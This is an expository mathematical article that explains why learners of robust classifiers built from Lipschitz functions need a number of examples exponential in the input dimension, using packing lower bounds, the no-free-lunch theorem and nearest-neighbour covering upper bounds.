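# Why Lipschitz learners need exponentially many samples in input dimension for robust classification

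## Robust classification and Lipschitz functions

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog" or "cat". A learning algorithm, or learner, builds a classifier from training examples, which are inputs with their correct labels. Many classifiers that do well on ordinary new inputs fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input, called an adversarial perturbation. Work on this problem goes back more than two decades, according to *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), and it grew into a large field after studies of image classifiers drew wide attention to it in 2013.

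The defences differ in what they can guarantee. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes adversarial training as adding altered inputs to the training examples, which makes successful attacks harder to find but doesn't rule them out. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to copies of an input and takes a vote among the resulting predictions, usually several thousand per input. Lipschitz networks limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, so a one-line calculation can prove that no small perturbation alters the answer. This proof requires no extra predictions, but the networks may need far more training data, since in the worst case a learner needs a number of examples exponential in the number of input coordinates.

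### Perturbations, norms and two kinds of error

An image is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. Each value is between 0 and 1.

Two distances are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any single coordinate. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, if every pixel in a four-pixel grey image with brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) shifts up or down by 0.03, the ℓ∞ distance between the original and the new image is 0.03, and the ℓ2 distance is 0.06.

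The gap between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance can grow with the number of coordinates, so a radius means little without its norm. The usual ℓ∞ radius in CIFAR-10 experiments is about 0.031, or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. An adversary who shifts all 3,072 coordinates by that much moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 that Prach and Lampert treat as common in the literature.

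The adversary can replace a test input x with any x′ such that dist(x, x′) ≤ r, where r is the perturbation radius. These points form a ball around x, which is round in ℓ2 and a cube of side 2r in ℓ∞.

A classifier's clean error, or ordinary test error, is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input. Its robust error is the probability that the ball around a fresh input contains a point where the classifier's label differs from the input's true label. Since the ball contains the input itself, the robust error is at least as high as the clean error, and it can be far higher. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) had a clean error of about 6% but misclassified every test image under attack at ℓ∞ radius 0.031.

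The classifier with the lowest clean error does not always have the lowest robust error. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an extreme example in which inputs are spread along a line segment and the likelier label alternates over stretches shorter than the perturbation radius r. Picking the likelier label at every point minimises the clean error. But the ball of radius r around any input then contains points that get each label, so some point in the ball is misclassified whatever the input's true label, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "+1" is right half the time, and no perturbation can change its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

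Sample complexity measures how much data learning takes. The learner receives n examples, drawn independently from a distribution it does not know. In the definition that Hanneke and Shaeiri use, the sample complexity is the smallest n at which some learner comes within ε of the best robust error in a given class of classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. This is the "probably approximately correct", or PAC, framework, where δ covers "probably" and ε covers "approximately". If some classifier in the class has zero robust error, the problem is robustly realizable, and the learner's target is a robust error of at most ε. Because the learner must succeed on every distribution, sample complexity is a worst-case measure, and a particular distribution may require far fewer examples.

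### From the Lipschitz constant to the radius

Checking robustness by brute force means examining every point in a ball. The exact computation is NP-hard for general networks and impractical for large ones, but with Lipschitz functions we can check robustness without this search.

Most classifiers work by rounding. With two labels, +1 and −1, a real-valued score f(x) comes first, and the classifier returns its sign. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L such that

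|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′) for every pair of inputs x and x′.

Like the radius, L depends on the norm. Let f be the average brightness of an image. Changing each coordinate by up to 0.01 can change the average by up to 0.01, so L = 1 in ℓ∞. In ℓ2 the same function has L = 1/√d, about 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The Lipschitz constant describes the score, not the classifier. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that, apart from trivial cases, a classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two inputs on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close and still get labels that differ by 2.

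Now suppose that f has Lipschitz constant 1/r and that |f(x)| ≥ 1 at some input x. For any x′ closer to x than r,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ dist(x, x′) / r < 1 ≤ |f(x)|.

The value of f must change by at least |f(x)| to reach or cross zero. A perturbation smaller than r changes it by less, so the sign of f stays the same.

The inequality predates most of the literature on adversarial examples. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, wanted to extend large-margin classification to data that has distances but no natural coordinates, such as strings of text compared by the number of edits between them. They showed that if |f| is at least 1 on the training points, each of those points is at least 1/L from the boundary where f is zero. They called 1/L a margin, and it is also a radius within which robustness to an adversary is guaranteed.

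The condition |f(x)| ≥ 1 on the data fixes the scale of f. Dividing f by a thousand also divides its Lipschitz constant L by a thousand but leaves every sign, and so every predicted label, unchanged. A small L therefore does not guarantee robustness by itself. The argument certifies a radius of |f(x)|/L at x, so when |f(x)| ≥ 1, setting L = 1/r guarantees a radius of at least r. Because the proof compares x only with points within distance r, Yang and colleagues require f to be only locally Lipschitz, meaning that it obeys the bound within distance r of the data.

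With more than two classes, the score has one output per class and the classifier picks the largest. Prach and Lampert use networks whose whole output vector has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant 1. The difference between any two outputs then has Lipschitz constant at most √2, so the predicted class cannot change within radius r if the correct output exceeds every other by more than √2 · r. At r = 36/255, the required margin is about 0.2. The certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that meet this condition. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because an input can fail the condition and still be classified correctly everywhere within the radius.

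### A robust classifier for separated data

Whether a suitable f exists depends on how close the classes come to each other. If a dog image and a cat image lie less than 2r apart, the point halfway between them is within r of both. Whatever label a classifier gives that point, an adversary can move one of the two images there and have it misclassified. Data are r-separated if any two inputs of different classes lie at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues found that standard image datasets meet this condition at the usual attack radii, except for a handful of duplicate or noisy images.

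Separation is also enough. Let P be the set of all positive inputs and N the set of all negative ones, and let dist(x, P) be the distance from x to the nearest point of P. Yang and colleagues define

f(x) = (dist(x, N) − dist(x, P)) / 2r.

The function f is positive when x is nearer to the positives and negative when x is nearer to the negatives. By the triangle inequality, moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any fixed set by at most t. The numerator of f is a difference of two such distances, so it changes by at most 2t. After division by 2r, the change in f is at most t/r, so f has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r. At a positive input, dist(x, P) is zero and dist(x, N) is at least 2r, so f(x) ≥ 1. Similarly, f(x) ≤ −1 at a negative input. Both conditions of the previous argument therefore hold at every input that can occur, and no perturbation smaller than r changes the classifier's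 answer.

Perturbations of length exactly r need separate treatment. If a positive and a negative input lie exactly 2r apart, their midpoint is at distance r from each. At that point f is zero, and no tie-breaking rule can help because the point would need both labels. The proof by Yang and colleagues allows distances up to and including r and does not resolve this tie. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri avoid it by requiring the smallest distance between the classes to be strictly greater than 2r. If an adversary then moves a positive input by at most r, the new point is within r of P and more than r from N, so f stays positive. By symmetry, negative inputs are also safe. The distance classifier therefore has zero robust error at radius r when the gap is larger than 2r, and at every radius below r when the gap is exactly 2r. The difference barely affects sample counts, since reducing r slightly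 turns the second case into the first.

For example, on the real line, let the positives fill [0, 0.25] and the negatives fill [0.5, 1], and take r = 0.1. In the gap between them, f(x) = (0.75 − 2x)/0.2, which falls at rate 10 = 1/r and crosses zero at 0.375. The adversary can move a positive input no higher than 0.35 and a negative input no lower than 0.4, so neither reaches the boundary.

The same conclusion also follows from an extension theorem. The labels +1 and −1 define a function on the data. Between classes, this function changes by 2 over a distance of at least 2r, so its Lipschitz constant on the data is at most 1/r. A 1934 theorem by McShane, which *The Price of Robustness* also uses, extends any Lipschitz function from a subset to the whole space without raising the constant. The argument works for any labeling in which points with different labels are at least 2r apart.

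### Existing is not the same as being easy to find

The distance classifier uses the distance to the set of dogs, and computing that distance requires every dog image the distribution could produce. A learner has only a finite list of examples. If it substitutes those for P and N in the formula, the sign of f becomes the label of the closest training example, which is the 1-nearest-neighbour rule. Yang and colleagues note that this rule and their classifier differ on any finite sample and coincide only in the limit of infinite data, or when the learner knows the full classes in advance.

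Von Luxburg and Bousquet derived the nearest-neighbour rule as a solution to the problem of finding the function with the smallest Lipschitz constant that has the right sign and |f| ≥ 1 on every training point. A learner can therefore fit its training data perfectly, with the smoothest function available and a wide margin around each training point, and still have no guarantee about a test input far from all of them.

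Other learners fail even with unlimited data. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri run a histogram rule on the two stretches of the line described above. The rule keeps halving the line into cells until no cell holds too many examples, then labels each cell by majority vote and empty cells −1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5, which borders the positives, never receives an example, so it is labelled −1. The rule makes no clean errors once the sample is large, but an adversary with radius 0.1 can push any positive input above 0.15 into the empty cell. With the two classes equally common, the robust error stays at 20%. For nearest neighbours, they prove that the robust error on separated data goes to zero, at any radius below r, as the sample grows, but the theorem doesn't give the number of examples needed.

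Prach and Lampert make the same point about human eyesight. People recognise objects accurately even when images are slightly perturbed, so an accurate and robust classifier exists for many image tasks. Its existence does not imply that a learner could find one from a reasonable amount of data.

### Packing, covering and VC dimension

To count examples, we need to measure how much room a space has. The packing number of a set is the largest number of points that fit in it with every pair at least a given distance apart. For the line segment from 0 to 1 and a minimum distance of 1/4, the packing number is 5, reached by the points 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that cover the set. On a line, balls of radius 1/4 are intervals of length 1/2, so the segment's covering number at that radius is 2.

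In a square of side 1 with ℓ∞ distance, balls are squares. A five-by-five grid gives a packing of 25 points, and four balls of radius 1/4 cover the square. In a cube, the packing number is 125 and the covering number is 8. Each new coordinate multiplies the packing number by 5 and the covering number by 2, so with ten coordinates they are 9,765,625 and 1,024.

The packing and covering numbers bound each other. If no further point can be added to a packing at distance s, every point of the set is within s of some packed point, so balls of radius s around the packed points cover the set. Conversely, if the points of a packing are more than 2s apart, no two of them lie in the same ball of radius s, so a covering by such balls needs at least one ball per packed point.

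The last tool, the VC dimension, measures the richness of a class of classifiers. A class shatters a set of points if, for every labelling of those points, some classifier in the class produces it. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, classifiers on a line that answer "+1" to the right of some cut and "−1" to the left can give a single point either label. With two points, they can never make the left one positive and the right one negative, so their VC dimension is 1. Straight lines in the plane shatter some sets of three points but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

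On a shattered set, the labels of some points carry no information about the labels of the rest, so a learner can only guess the label of a point it has not seen. This is why the sample complexity of ordinary learning, without an adversary, grows in proportion to the VC dimension. Without the margin condition, score functions with Lipschitz constant 1/r shatter every finite set of points, because a steep function with the required signs can be scaled down until its slope is small enough. Requiring |f| ≥ 1 at the points prevents this scaling, so the number of points the functions can shatter depends on how far apart the points are.

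Suppose the inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube, and the learner knows the norm, the radius r and that the classes are r-separated, but not where the classes are. Because the classes are r-separated, there is a robust classifier that rounds a function with Lipschitz constant 1/r. The remaining question is how many labelled examples the learner needs to find one.

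## The packing argument for the lower bound

The learner needs exponentially many examples because the input space contains a very large set of points that can take any combination of labels. If a coin toss decides each point's label, the learner must see most of the points before it can do well.

In the unit square with ℓ∞ distance and r = 0.1, for example, there are 36 grid points where each coordinate is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Any two of them are at least 0.2 apart, which is 2r. An adversary who moves a grid point by less than 0.1 keeps it inside a small square around its original position, and these squares do not overlap, so we can colour each one black or white independently. Each of the 2^36 colourings, about 69 billion, gives a classifier that this adversary cannot fool on the grid points.

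Now suppose that a coin toss decides the colour of each of the 36 squares, and that a learner sees 18 of them. Those 18 colours carry no information about the other 18, so any learner gets half of the unseen squares wrong on average, which is a quarter of all 36.

With ten coordinates, the same grid has about 60 million points. To prove the general case, we count the points, show that each labelling of them has a Lipschitz function that fits it, and use the coin tosses to bound the sample complexity.

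### How many separated points fit

We can count exactly in the cube [0,1]^d with ℓ∞ distance. The values 0, s, 2s and so on give ⌊1/s⌋ + 1 positions along one edge, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Using these values in every coordinate gives (⌊1/s⌋ + 1)^d points. Any two of these points differ by at least s in some coordinate, so their ℓ∞ distance is at least s.

No other arrangement holds more points. Let k = ⌊1/s⌋ + 1. Cutting each edge of the cube into k equal intervals divides the cube into k^d boxes of side 1/k. Since k is larger than 1/s, each side is shorter than s, and two points in the same box would be less than s apart. Each box therefore holds at most one point, and the packing number is exactly k^d. For s = 0.2, this is 6^d.

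A ball in another norm has no such convenient grid, but comparing volumes still gives a lower bound. Akpinar (2019) proves this bound for any norm in *Lecture 4*, notes from a graduate course in statistical theory. The proof starts with one point in the unit ball and adds more, each more than s away from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. As noted in the previous section, balls of radius s around these points then cover the unit ball, which Lin and Roch (2021) state as a lemma in *Lecture 18*.

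If M is the number of chosen points, the total volume of these M balls is therefore at least the volume V of the unit ball. Shrinking a ball by a factor s multiplies its volume by s^d, whatever the norm. Hence

M · s^d · V ≥ V, which gives M ≥ (1/s)^d.

The volume V cancels, so the bound does not depend on the shape of the ball.

Comparing volumes also gives an upper limit on M, so the procedure has to stop. Balls of radius s/2 around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + s/2, so M ≤ (1 + 2/s)^d. For s = 0.2, the packing number of the unit ball is therefore between 5^d and 11^d. In ℓ∞, the unit ball is the cube [−1, 1]^d, and a grid with 11 values per axis reaches the upper limit exactly.

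The lower limit is valid but can be far below the number of points that actually fit, because balls of radius s around the packed points overlap a great deal. In the smaller cube [0,1]^d with d = 10 and s = 0.2, comparing volumes guarantees only 2.5^10 points, about 9,500, while the grid has about 60 million points.

### A Lipschitz function for every labelling

Let the points x₁, …, x_M lie at least 2r apart, and give each point xᵢ a label yᵢ, either +1 or −1, in any way. We need a function with Lipschitz constant 1/r that equals yᵢ at each xᵢ. The extension theorem from the previous section already provides one, but we can also write one down:

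f(x) = yᵢ · (1 − dist(x, xᵢ)/r) if x is within r of xᵢ, and f(x) = 0 if x is within r of none of the points.

The graph of f is flat except for a cone centered at each point. The cone points up if the label is +1 and down if it is −1. Each cone has height 1 and slope 1/r, so its base has radius r. Since the points are at least 2r apart, the cones do not overlap.

The only place where the slope might exceed 1/r is between an upward cone and a downward one. Let x lie at distance a from the peak of an upward cone and x′ at distance b from the tip of a downward cone. Then

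f(x) − f(x′) = (1 − a/r) + (1 − b/r) = (2r − a − b)/r.

The two centres are at least 2r apart, so by the triangle inequality x and x′ are at least 2r − a − b apart. The change in f is therefore at most dist(x, x′)/r, as required.

At every point less than r from xᵢ, f has the same sign as yᵢ, so the rounded function makes no error under any perturbation smaller than r. On the grid, neighbours are exactly 2r apart, so no classifier can also withstand perturbations of length r when neighbours have different labels. In the unit ball, the procedure above chose points more than s apart, so with s = 2r the distance classifier from the previous section also withstands perturbations of length exactly r.

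The spacing 2r, or 2/L for Lipschitz constant L, is also the smallest that works. If functions with constant L can produce every labelling of a set with |f| ≥ 1, then for any two points in the set, some function is at least 1 at one and at most −1 at the other. Its values differ by at least 2, so the points must be at least 2/L apart. The size of the largest set that such functions can shatter with this margin therefore equals the packing number at distance 2/L.

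### Labels from coin tosses

Let the input distribution be uniform over the M points. A separate fair coin toss fixes each point's label before learning starts, so a point that appears twice has the same label both times. The learner receives n examples, where n is at most M/2.

The examples show the learner at most n different points. A fresh test input is therefore a point it has not seen with probability at least 1 − n/M, which is at least 1/2. The label of an unseen point is independent of everything in the training data, so the learner's classifier gets it wrong with probability exactly 1/2. The expected error is then at least

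1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.

This is an average over both the coin tosses and the sample. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so for at least one fixed labelling the expected error over samples is at least 1/4. Fixing that labelling removes the coin tosses and leaves a noiseless distribution with r-separated classes, for which a rounded 1/r-Lipschitz function has zero robust error.

In the unit ball, M is at least (1/2r)^d, or (L/2)^d. So for every learner there is a robustly realizable problem on which

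n ≤ ½ · (L/2)^d

examples leave an expected error of at least 1/4. If L is larger than 2, this number grows exponentially with d.

The definition of sample complexity in the previous section requires a small error with high probability, while this bound is about the average error. Since the error can never exceed 1, if it were above 1/8 with probability less than 1/7, its average would be below 1/7 · 1 + 6/7 · 1/8 = 1/4, contradicting the bound. So with this many examples, the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, and no learner can guarantee an error of at most 1/8 with probability higher than 6/7.

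The bad labelling depends on the learner, because for every labelling there is a program that ignores its data and always returns the classifier that fits that labelling perfectly. But for any given learner, almost all labellings are bad. If the labels are random and the learner has seen half of the 60 million points in the ten-dimensional grid, its errors on the other half behave like 30 million coin tosses, and the share of heads in so many tosses is almost always very close to one half. For any given sample of points, fewer than one labelling in a trillion trillion gives the learner an error below 49.9% on the unseen points.

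### A cube with r = 0.1

A perturbation radius of 0.1 corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of 10 and a spacing of 0.2, so the cube [0,1]^d has 6^d grid points.

| Input dimension d | Grid points, 6^d | Examples that do not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 18 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 3,888 |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 30,233,088 |
| 20 | about 3.7 quadrillion | about 1.8 quadrillion |

At d = 10, a learner with 30 million examples still has an expected error of at least 25% on some labelling. Ten coordinates are very few for machine learning, since even a grey image of four by four pixels has sixteen. Going from 10 to 20 coordinates squares the number of grid points, so the same error bound holds even with about 1.8 quadrillion labelled examples. Collecting that many at a million per second would take about 58 years.

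An error of 25% is also a lenient target. On this distribution, a learner can do no better than memorise the labels it has seen and guess the rest. A given point is missing from all n draws with probability (1 − 1/M)^n, so this learner's expected error is ½ · (1 − 1/M)^n, or roughly ½ · e^(−n/M). With d = 10, the expected error is still 18% after 60 million examples, and reducing it to 1% takes about 237 million.

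With a less even distribution, the learner needs even more examples to reach a small error. Suppose n is at least M − 1, every grid point except one has probability 1/n, and the last point has all the remaining probability. Most of the sample is then copies of that last point. Each of the M − 1 rare points stays unseen with probability close to 1/e, and each unseen point adds 1/(2n) to the expected error, for a total of about (M − 1)/(2en). To bring the error down to ε, the learner needs about (M − 1)/(2eε) examples, which is about 1.1 billion for ε = 1% and d = 10. The lower bound therefore grows as M/ε.

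The same count for CIFAR-10 shows how extreme the worst case is. At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8 brightness steps, 2r is 16 steps. The levels 0, 16, 32, …, 240 give sixteen values per coordinate, and every combination of them is a valid image. With 3,072 coordinates, there are 16^3,072 such images, a number with 3,700 digits. Yet ordinary networks reach a clean error of about 6% with 50,000 training images, so the labels of photographs are clearly far from random. The bound applies to a learner that is given only the radius and the separation and must work for any labelling they allow.

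### Any learner, and without an adversary

The proof uses the Lipschitz condition only to show that a robust classifier exists for each labelling. The coin-toss step puts no condition on the learner. The learner may return a Lipschitz function, a decision tree or a table of memorised answers, and it may use random choices and unlimited computing time. Giving it the input distribution doesn't help, because the grid points and their probabilities carry no information about the unseen labels. Even if the learner could choose which n points to have labelled, at least M/2 points would remain unlabelled, and its expected error would still be at least 1/4.

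The proof also measures error only on unperturbed grid points, so the error of 1/4 is clean error. This means that ordinary accuracy on these distributions already requires exponentially many examples. The bound also holds for robust learning, because robust error is at least as high as clean error. The radius r affects the bound only by setting how far apart the classes are, and so how many points can be labeled independently.

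### The no-free-lunch theorem

The coin-toss step is a standard result in learning theory, the no-free-lunch theorem. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out a textbook version in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. For every learner that receives m examples from a domain with more than 2m points, there is a distribution on which some classifier has zero error but the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. These constants are the same as above and come from the same calculation.

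The formal proof replaces the random labels in the argument above with an average over all labellings. A set of 2m points has 2^(2m) possible labellings. We fix which points appear in the training sample and choose a point v that does not. We then pair up the labellings that agree everywhere except at v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner returns the same classifier for both. That classifier is right at v under one labelling and wrong under the other, so the error at v, averaged over all labellings, is exactly 1/2. At least half of the points in the set are unseen, so the average error is at least 1/4.

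People usually take the theorem to mean that no learner works for every task, so learning requires some prior knowledge. Under separation, which is one form of prior knowledge, any two inputs less than 2r apart have the same label, so one labelled example determines the label of every possible input within that distance. Without this assumption, the theorem applies to arbitrarily large sets of points, and no finite sample is enough for every task. Separation restricts the theorem to sets of points whose labels can still be chosen independently, and the largest such set is a packing at distance 2r. In a bounded space this packing is finite, so a finite sample is enough, but the required sample size is still exponential in d.

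Textbooks also combine the no-free-lunch theorem with a grid to study ordinary classification without an adversary, where the smoothness condition applies to the label probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability that an input x in the unit cube has the label +1, and suppose that p has Lipschitz constant c. For a whole number c, a grid with spacing 1/c has (c + 1)^d points. Any assignment of the probabilities 0 and 1 to these points satisfies the condition, because p changes by at most 1 between points that are at least 1/c apart. The theorem then implies that with fewer than (c + 1)^d / 2 examples, every learner has an expected error of at least 1/4 on some such distribution, even though the best possible classifier makes no errors. Textbooks usually use this result to show that the nearest-neighbour rule suffers from the "curse of dimensionality" and that no other rule can avoid it.

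This is the cube bound in different notation. The score f = 2p − 1 ranges from −1 to 1 and has Lipschitz constant L = 2c, so the spacing 1/c equals 2/L. With c = 5 we get L = 10, r = 0.1 and 6^d grid points, as before. The textbook result uses ℓ2 distance, but the same grid works for both norms because the ℓ2 distance between two points is never smaller than their ℓ∞ distance. The bound of 30 million examples at d = 10 therefore also holds for an adversary with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1.

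### A lower bound stated for Lipschitz learners

In Theorem 4.3 of *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) prove a lower bound specifically for learners that return Lipschitz functions. Most of the paper is about how steep a function must be to fit noisy labels, and this theorem adds a result about small samples.

The inputs lie in the unit ball of any norm, and the labels lie between −1 and 1. The labels contain noise with variance σ², which is positive and at most 1/2. The measure of error is the squared error (f(x) − y)² and not the share of wrong labels. The learner must return a function with Lipschitz constant at most L. For any number α between 0 and 1/2, the theorem provides a distribution on which

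n < ½ · (2L / (1 − 2α))^d implies an expected squared error of at least min(1/4, α) + σ².

No predictor can have an error below σ², so min(1/4, α) is the avoidable part. Wu and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, a learner restricted to a constant L needs exponentially many examples for a good result.

Their proof takes an arbitrary finite set of inputs and a spacing η, and considers two cases.

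In the first case, two inputs x₁ and x₂ in the set are closer than η. The distribution puts half of the probability on each, with labels that are mostly +1 at x₁ and mostly −1 at x₂. A function with constant L can change by at most Lη between them. Leaving out the noise, its expected squared error is

½(f(x₁) − 1)² + ½(f(x₂) + 1)² ≥ 1 − (f(x₁) − f(x₂)) ≥ 1 − Lη.

The first inequality comes from expanding the squares and dropping the nonnegative terms ½f(x₁)² and ½f(x₂)². With noise included, the proof uses the weaker bound ½ − Lη + σ².

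In the second case, all inputs in the set are at least η apart. Wu and colleagues use a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for noisy labels. If n is less than half the size of the set, the expected squared error is at least (1 + σ²)/2 for some labelling, which is at least 1/4 + σ² because σ² is at most 1/2. The largest such set has at least (1/η)^d points, by the volume comparison. Choosing η = (½ − α)/L makes ½ − Lη equal to α and (1/η)^d equal to the expression in the theorem.

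The problem is in the first case, which does not depend on n. Even if the training data contain x₁ and x₂ a million times each with correct labels, the learner still has an error of at least 1 − Lη, because the Lipschitz function it must return cannot change fast enough to fit both points.

As α approaches 1/2, the threshold grows without limit, while the guaranteed avoidable error stays at 1/4. With L = 10 and d = 10, for example, the threshold is ½ · 25^10, or about 48 trillion examples, at α = 0.1, and ½ · 1,000^10, or 5 × 10^29, at α = 0.49. So for any sample size, the theorem provides a distribution on which an L-Lipschitz learner does badly. This is true, but it doesn't separate too little data from enough, as a bound on sample complexity should.

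The cause is the spacing η, which is always below 1/(2L) because α is positive. Over that distance, a function with Lipschitz constant L changes by less than 1/2, while opposite labels differ by 2. The spacing also contributes to the error in the second case, along with the lack of data. Consider a grid with spacing η in ℓ∞, with coin-toss labels and no noise, and match each point with a neighbour. About half of these pairs have opposite labels. On such a pair, the best L-Lipschitz function takes values close to +1/4 and −1/4, which leaves a squared error of more than (3/4)², or about 0.56, at both points. Averaged over all pairs, the error is at least 0.28, which exceeds the theorem's 1/4 even for a learner that knows every label.

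With L = 1/r, the spacing is less than r/2, but separated classes must be 2r apart. The hard distributions in the theorem can therefore have opposite labels so close together that no classifier could be robust at radius r. The values +1/4 and −1/4 have the correct signs, so the function classifies both points correctly when there is no adversary, but a score of 1/4 certifies a radius of only r/4.

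Two close points with opposite labels cause error for every function with Lipschitz constant L. Spacing the points 2/L apart avoids this, because every labelling then has such a function that fits it with zero squared error and zero robust error. The error of 1/4 therefore comes entirely from labels the learner has not seen, and more data would remove it.

The correction lowers the number raised to the power d from at least 2L to L/2, a factor of at least four for every coordinate. With L = 10 and d = 10, the threshold in the unit ball drops from more than 5 trillion examples to about 4.9 million. Both thresholds grow exponentially with d, so Wu and colleagues' general conclusion holds for any fixed L above 2. For smaller L, which means a radius above 1/2, the volume comparison guarantees no more than a single point, and whether any exponential growth remains depends on the norm.

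## The covering argument for the matching upper bound

Exponentially many examples are also enough. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, works when most test inputs have a training example close by. If we cut the cube into small cells and draw a few dozen times as many examples as there are cells, almost every test input will share a cell with a training example.

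Suppose the inputs lie in the cube [0,1]^d and any two inputs of different classes are strictly more than 2r apart, which avoids ties at exactly 2r. The adversary moves a test input by at most r′, where r′ < r.

### Nearest neighbours in a cube

We cut each edge of the cube into ⌈1/s⌉ intervals of length at most s, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This makes K = ⌈1/s⌉^d cells. Two points in the same cell are at most s apart in ℓ∞.

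Take one cell and let p be the probability that an input falls in it. The test input lands there while all n training examples miss it with probability

p · (1 − p)^n ≤ p · e^(−np) ≤ 1/(en).

The last step holds because p · e^(−np) is largest at p = 1/n. Summing over all K cells shows that the probability that the test input's cell contains no training example is at most K/(en) for any distribution. The worst case has many cells of probability 1/n, like the uneven distribution that made the lower bound grow as M/ε.

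Now let s = r and r′ = r/2, and suppose that the test input x shares its cell with a training example z. They are at most r apart, so they belong to the same class. The adversary moves x to x′. By the triangle inequality,

dist(x′, z) ≤ r/2 + r = 3r/2,

while every training example of the other class is more than 2r − r/2 = 3r/2 from x′. The training example closest to x′ therefore has the right label, even if it is not z.

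Theorem 2 of Prach and Lampert combines these two steps. If some classifier is robust at ℓ∞ radius r, then

n ≥ 37 · ⌈1/r⌉^d

examples give the nearest-neighbour rule an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius r/2. The factor is 37 because 1/(37e) is just under 1%. For r = 0.1 and d = 10 there are 10 billion cells, so 370 billion examples suffice. For CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius, the same formula gives a number with 4,626 digits.

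The formula counts every cell, but cells where no input can fall add nothing to the error, and photographs occupy very few cells. Prach and Lampert measured how the distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to its nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. It shrinks about as it would for 28-dimensional data, so halving the distance would take 2^28, or about 270 million, times as many images. They estimate that bringing the typical distance close to 1 would take at least 10^31 images, which makes the rule impractical.

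The same proof works for any r′ below r if s = 2(r − r′). The training example in the same cell is then at most 2r − r′ from x′, and every example of the other class is farther away. The number of cells becomes ⌈1/(2(r − r′))⌉^d, which grows without limit as r′ approaches r.

### The cost in ℓ2

In ℓ2, opposite corners of a cell with side s are s√d apart. For all points of a cell to be within r of each other, the side must shrink to r/√d, and the number of cells rises to about (√d/r)^d. Prach and Lampert give this growth as c^d · d^(d/2) for some constant c. With r = 0.1 and d = 10, each edge needs 32 intervals, and the bound rises from 370 billion examples to about 42 quadrillion.

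Using cells of another shape would not remove the factor d^(d/2). The volume of an ℓ2 ball of fixed radius shrinks like (C/√d)^d for some constant C, so the number of such balls needed to cover the cube grows like d^(d/2), up to a constant factor per coordinate. Comparing volumes also gives a similar factor in the packing lower bound. The factor arises because the cube's diagonal has length √d, which grows with d while r stays fixed. If the inputs lie in the ℓ2 unit ball instead, the covering number at radius s is at most (1 + 2/s)^d, without the extra factor.

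### Counting Lipschitz functions

The nearest-neighbour proof assumes separated classes and noiseless labels. Another proof, which covers the set of Lipschitz functions instead of the set of inputs, can work without either assumption.

Consider all functions on the cube with values between −1 and 1 and ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant at most L. Let the distance between two functions be the largest difference between their values at any point. The covering number N(a) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within a of one of them.

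To bound N(a), cut the cube into ⌈L/a⌉^d boxes with sides of at most a/L. Within a box, f differs from its value at the centre by at most a/2. Next, cut the range from −1 to 1 into ⌈2/a⌉ intervals of length a, the last of which may run past 1. Replacing the value at each centre by the midpoint of its interval costs at most another a/2. The result is a step function within a of f. With ⌈2/a⌉ choices per box, there are at most

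⌈2/a⌉^(⌈L/a⌉^d)

such step functions. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (2011) proves a bound of this form for any metric space, with (8/a)^m functions, where m is the number of balls in a fine cover of the space.

Most of these step functions never arise, because f cannot jump. The centres of neighbouring boxes are at most a/L apart, so f changes by at most a between them, and its value either stays in the same interval or moves to an adjacent one. Now walk through the boxes row by row, always stepping to a neighbour. The first box has ⌈2/a⌉ options and every later box at most three, so

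N(a) ≤ ⌈2/a⌉ · 3^(⌈L/a⌉^d − 1),

and ln N(a) is at most about 1.1 · (L/a)^d. The idea goes back to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959), in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*. On an irregular connected set the walk may have to revisit boxes, but *On the convergence of maximum variance unfolding* (2012) shows that its length stays within a constant factor of the number of boxes.

The exponential growth is also unavoidable. If we make the cones from the packing argument slightly taller than a and place their centres slightly more than 2a/L apart, two functions with different patterns of upward and downward cones differ by more than 2a at some centre, so no single function is within a of both. About (L/2a)^d cones fit, so ln N(a) is at least about 0.7 · (L/2a)^d.

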